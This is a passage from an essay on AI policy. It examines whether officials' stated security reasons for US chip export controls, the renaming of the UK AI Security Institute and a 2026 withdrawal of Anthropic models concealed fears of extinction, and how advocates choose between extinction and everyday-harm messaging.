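The bureau explained that the rule applied to civilian buyers as well as military ones because China deliberately mixes its civilian and military industries, so an exporter often can't tell where a chip will end up. The bureau also noted China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030 and said openly that it wanted to limit China's ability to develop AI for purposes contrary to American interests. But it did not predict that AI would soon become vastly more powerful, and it did not mention losing control of it.

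Some officials expected AI to become vastly more powerful. Ben Buchanan, a former White House special adviser on AI, described this view in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025. He said that a small group arrived at the White House in 2021 convinced that computing power would determine how good AI became. They based this partly on 2020 research on scaling laws, which describe how models improve as developers use more computing power. Buchanan's view was on record before he took office, since he had argued in *Foreign Affairs* in the summer of 2020 that the United States should worry less about data and more about computing power.

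He was also asked, in effect, whether the controls depended on expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. He said they did not. Officials had justified the controls by citing nuclear weapons, code-breaking and other uses that mattered even without very powerful AI, he said, and "everything in that justification is completely true". In *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, a March 2025 interview with Ezra Klein of the *New York Times*, Buchanan similarly called the controls "a robustly good thing" that the administration could do early to buy time.

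Chris McGuire, a civil servant who worked on technology at the National Security Council, gives much the same account on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*. Some colleagues were certain that the scaling laws would hold, while McGuire thought it a strong possibility, but they all thought the return on the policy was "very positive, no matter what". He listed battlefield decisions, autonomous weapons, cyberattacks and the economic benefits of being ahead as their worries about powerful AI, but did not mention extinction.

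If we substitute the expectation of very powerful AI for the extinction reason, these accounts fit version 1 or version 2. Both men say the published reasons were good enough without that expectation, which rules out versions 3 and 4 if we take them at their word. It is harder to say whether they would have acted on the published reasons alone. Buchanan's story suggests that excitement about scaling got the group started, as in version 2. But McGuire points out that the first Trump administration had already used the same legal device in 2020 to keep the Chinese company Huawei from getting chips for its 5G network equipment, so officials were evidently willing to restrict chips without any particular view about AGI.

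We should allow for hindsight in these accounts. By 2025, having believed in scaling early made an official look good, and a former official who still wants the controls has a reason to say they never depended on a forecast. Buchanan also disclosed that he now advises Anthropic and other AI companies. A memo from 2022 would be better evidence than any of these accounts.

Even the broader reason was public. In a speech the month before the rule, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips, a passage that ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained* quotes. That aim is much wider than keeping chips away from weapons designers.

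Sullivan has discussed extinction openly since leaving office. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, a 2025 podcast, he sorted the questions about AI into security, economics, society and a fourth category of existential risks and opportunities. He said he took the fourth category seriously but called it "too imponderable at the moment" and said he concentrated on the other three. According to The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*, he also ran a planning exercise in 2022 on a US-Chinese AI race that considered the arrival of AGI. This shows that he thought about extreme outcomes, but not that he supported the controls because of them, and his ranking of the four categories suggests that he didn't.

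Officials later expanded the controls, changing the technical threshold in 2023 and then adding high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a worldwide framework covering chips and the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of certain closed AI models. Its press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), again cited national security and foreign policy. The second Trump administration declined to enforce the framework. It also blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, reversed that decision in July, and agreed in December to allow sales of the more powerful H200.

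All these versions had gaps that fit poorly with the stated purpose. For instance, McGuire says that a Chinese company could legally train its models on American cloud services. Buchanan would have liked a near-total ban on selling chipmaking equipment to China from the start, but the administration negotiated with the Dutch and the Japanese instead. The gaps have ordinary explanations, including diplomacy and, according to McGuire, some people's preference for having Chinese developers on American clouds, where the government could cut them off. The gaps fit no better with a hidden fear of extinction, since someone who mainly feared losing control of AI would have wanted limits on American developers, and the 2022 rule had none.

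McGuire gave another reason in a June 2026 interview for Schneider's *Emergency Pod* (2026). He said that regulating AI at home is difficult and that a big lead over China gives the government time to do it properly. He called this one of the key points underlying all the controls, but the bureau did not give this reason in 2022. The reason is compatible with fear of extinction, but also with wanting time to deal with cyberattacks or job losses. McGuire spoke only about national security and the effects on business.

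### The renaming of the UK institute

Rishi Sunak's government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023. Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, traces its founding to Sunak's repeated meetings with prominent advocates of AI safety. Sunak openly discussed the extreme version of their worry. In a speech that October, shortly before the institute opened and he hosted an international summit on AI safety, he quoted a statement by AI experts that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He added that people need not lose sleep over it yet.

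The UK's AI Safety Institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, after Labour had come to power. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) describes the new focus as harms with a clear perpetrator, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government said that bias and freedom of speech were outside the institute's remit. Security usually means protection against an attacker, whereas safety also covers things that go wrong by themselves. The center, an American advocacy group, argued that an institute that looks only at misuse is like an aviation regulator that checks who is flying the plane but not whether the plane works.

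This criticism applies better to the announcement than to what the institute did next. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on keeping AI systems under control. It therefore publicly continued at least some of its work on malfunction.

Officials may have kept working on loss of control and changed the institute's name to make that work more respectable, or they may simply have thought "security" described the same work better. They would have done the same things in either case. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, noted that the renaming followed a summit in Paris at which the US vice president, JD Vance, criticised AI safety efforts. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* linked the new name to the government's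 wish to attract technology companies. Both of these other explanations are plausible, but neither rests on a document about why ministers chose the name.

We therefore can't say which of the four versions fits. To place a minister in version 3, we would need evidence that the minister feared losing control of AI and thought the threats from criminals and hostile states too weak to justify the institute. The published statements show neither. The institute also matches the test case only loosely, because it studies and tests models and doesn't force anyone to do anything, so renaming it needed less justification than a law would.

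### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then the most powerful model available, on a Tuesday in June 2026 and had taken it offline by that Friday. McGuire explained to Schneider that the Commerce Department had sent the company a private "is-informed" letter, a notice that a firm needs a licence for a particular export. American law can also treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Anthropic would have had to check every user's nationality and possibly lock out some of its own staff, so it withdrew the model altogether. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) reports that the order affected Anthropic's two most advanced models and that they returned on July 1.

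The trigger was apparently a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, which Amazon's chief executive had raised with the administration. That would be a security reason, and the models' return in less than three weeks is consistent with officials wanting a particular flaw fixed. Officials who feared losing control of any model this capable would probably not have been satisfied so quickly. But a political bargain between the company and the government would also explain the quick return, and outsiders can't check which explanation is right because the letter isn't public.

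The order fit its stated purpose poorly. McGuire complained that it shut out Canadians while loopholes still let the chips used to make such models go to China. It did not legally target Americans with criminal intentions. He attributed much of this to haste and to an administration that had changed its mind about regulating AI within a few months. He also mentioned the personal animosity between the government and Anthropic. The choice of legal tool may also explain a good deal. Export law deals with foreigners, so an official who wanted a model offline by the weekend and had no other power to order it would have produced a rule that looked aimed at foreigners.

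This case doesn't fit any of the four versions, because all of them begin with a minister giving the public a reason. In Schwartzman's terms, it falls short at an earlier stage, where officials must tell the people they govern their reason. Anthropic got a letter, but its customers got only a notice that the model was unavailable. Since officials published no reason, we can't ask whether they believed it, and outsiders can't test it.

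The government has since kept details of its general approach secret too. An executive order that June set up a voluntary framework for testing models before release, and McGuire said that the government's standards for evaluating them were classified. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026) reported that officials were still withholding details five months later. Some of this secrecy may be justified, since a published list of dangerous capabilities could help people who want to misuse them. But the secrecy is consistent with a strong security reason, a weak one or a different reason altogether, so we can't infer from it which one officials had.

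### Why advocates may prefer other reasons

Officials often get their arguments from advocates, and some advocates have openly discussed whether to talk about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case against it in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They think AI could cause human extinction and want policies to prevent it, but they doubt that warning about extinction will get the public to act. Their reasons are that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and pay less attention to dangers unlike any they have experienced. They acknowledge that they are inferring this from studies of other subjects and have no direct experiments on AI.

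In October 2025 they tested 18 messages in a survey of 1,063 people in the United States. The messages covered six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones that would make them most and least likely to do something such as sign a petition or contact a representative. A typical respondent saw each message about three times.

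Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Messages about children also scored well, and more consistently. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall and lowest or second lowest in most groups, though they ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. The jobs messages had a drawback, because people in focus groups cared a lot about their jobs but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility and not as a political matter.

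The method measures only how messages compare with one another, so one theme would have come last whether all 18 messages moved people to act or none did. With only three messages per theme, one badly worded message could also lower a theme's average, as the researchers say happened with mental health.

The test does not show that security arguments work better either. None of the six themes was about keeping AI from hostile states. The closest, weapons of mass destruction, did better than existential risk but got only modest engagement, mostly from Trump voters and the oldest respondents. The study gives more support for a speech about jobs than for the minister's speech. A minister trying to persuade a few undecided legislators also has a different problem from a campaign trying to collect petition signatures.

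Trippenbach and colleagues hope that pressure over everyday harms will lead to general measures, such as independent audits and testing before release, that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. Advocates who use this strategy are much like the minister in version 1 or 2 if they believe that protecting children is enough to justify audits, and closer to the insincere minister in version 3 if they think it isn't. An official who repeats the child-protection argument may be sincere even if the advocate who wrote it was not.

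Some advocates who take this approach are frank about it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes John Sherman, who runs a group that warns about AI, as saying that his main concern is extinction but that "we have to take side roads". He wants campaigners to approach people worried about their children or a data centre near their home. He said this on the record, so a journalist can report it, but a parent who hears only about chatbots may never read the interview.

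Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, doubts that changing the argument will achieve much. In 2023, he says, advocates talked to conservatives about national security and to liberals about reining in big technology companies, and this worked because politicians knew little about AI. By 2025, politicians had formed opinions and could easily look up who had said what. Leicht thinks people would notice if the head of AI safety came back as the head of AI security with the same demands, and that a new name helps only if the demands change too. He also worries, according to Transformer, that a popular movement built on everyone's complaints about AI would drop its demands about extinction.

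Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advise people to name extinction openly. Soares, in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, gives four reasons:

- People are good at spotting dishonesty. Arguments about problems that the speaker thinks are secondary tend to sound slightly wrong, and the speaker then looks either confused or untrustworthy.
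- Hiding the fear is probably unnecessary. Soares describes dinners in Washington at which guests cautiously raised AI-assisted terrorism, and an elected official replied that he was more worried about an AI that could improve itself and wipe everyone out, perhaps within three years.
- Solutions to other problems won't solve this one. A policy against deepfakes or bioterrorism will not stop companies from building something they can't control.
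- There may not be time to start with familiar issues and work up to extinction over many years.

The point about solutions is the most persuasive because it doesn't depend on guessing how audiences will react. The claim about reception rests mostly on the pair's own conversations, and officials who agree to dinner with someone known for warning about extinction are probably more sympathetic than most. Soares also lists former national security officials who praised the book. Jon Wolfsthal, once a special assistant to the president, called the book a compelling case that superhuman AI would almost certainly annihilate humanity. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, was more doubtful about extinction but still wanted precautions. As former officials, they had less to lose than a serving minister.

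This advice conflicts less with the message test than it appears to. A survey of the general public found that warnings about extinction were the least likely to get people to act, whereas Soares mostly reports on private talks with policymakers. Such warnings may be a poor way to rally the public and still be worth giving to a legislator. The elected official at the dinner was willing to state his fear in a room where others were avoiding it. Soares doesn't name him, so we can't check whether he says the same thing to voters.

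### How the reason behind a rule shapes it

A rule's strictness can depend on the reason behind it, as its scope did in the earlier example of a clause on in-house use. A minister mainly worried about hostile states and terrorists will be strictest towards enemies and fairly relaxed about allies, and can usually grant a reliable buyer a licence. A minister mainly worried about losing control of AI will ask whether a model's own developer can manage it, will treat a trusted domestic company much like a foreign one, and might forbid some models outright.

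The two reasons also lead to different views about when a rule should end. A legislator might propose that a model stop needing a permit under the AI rule as soon as anyone can download an equally capable one from abroad. The security reason supports this clause, because if terrorists can already get the foreign model, restricting the domestic one costs its developer money and protects hardly anybody. If the government expects foreign developers to catch up in nine months, each permit requirement should last roughly that long.

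If the reason for the requirement is the risk of extinction, the clause makes little sense. The foreign release doesn't make the domestic model easier to control, and it adds a second dangerous model. A minister who feared extinction would want the requirement to last until someone had shown how to control such models, and would treat the foreign release as a reason to seek an international agreement.

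After the order against Anthropic, McGuire wondered what the government would do when open models, which anyone can download, caught up with Mythos, an earlier Anthropic model whose hacking abilities had alarmed Washington. He guessed that this might take about eight months. He said he didn't see how officials could allow it if they took their own reasoning seriously, but the United States has no power to stop developers in other countries.

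Even the minister in version 1 would have trouble with the proposed clause. There might be honest security objections to it, such as that nobody can reliably tell when two models are equally capable. If the minister finds those objections weak and still wants to defeat the clause, the extinction reason is the real motive, and the minister has to either state it or let the clause pass.
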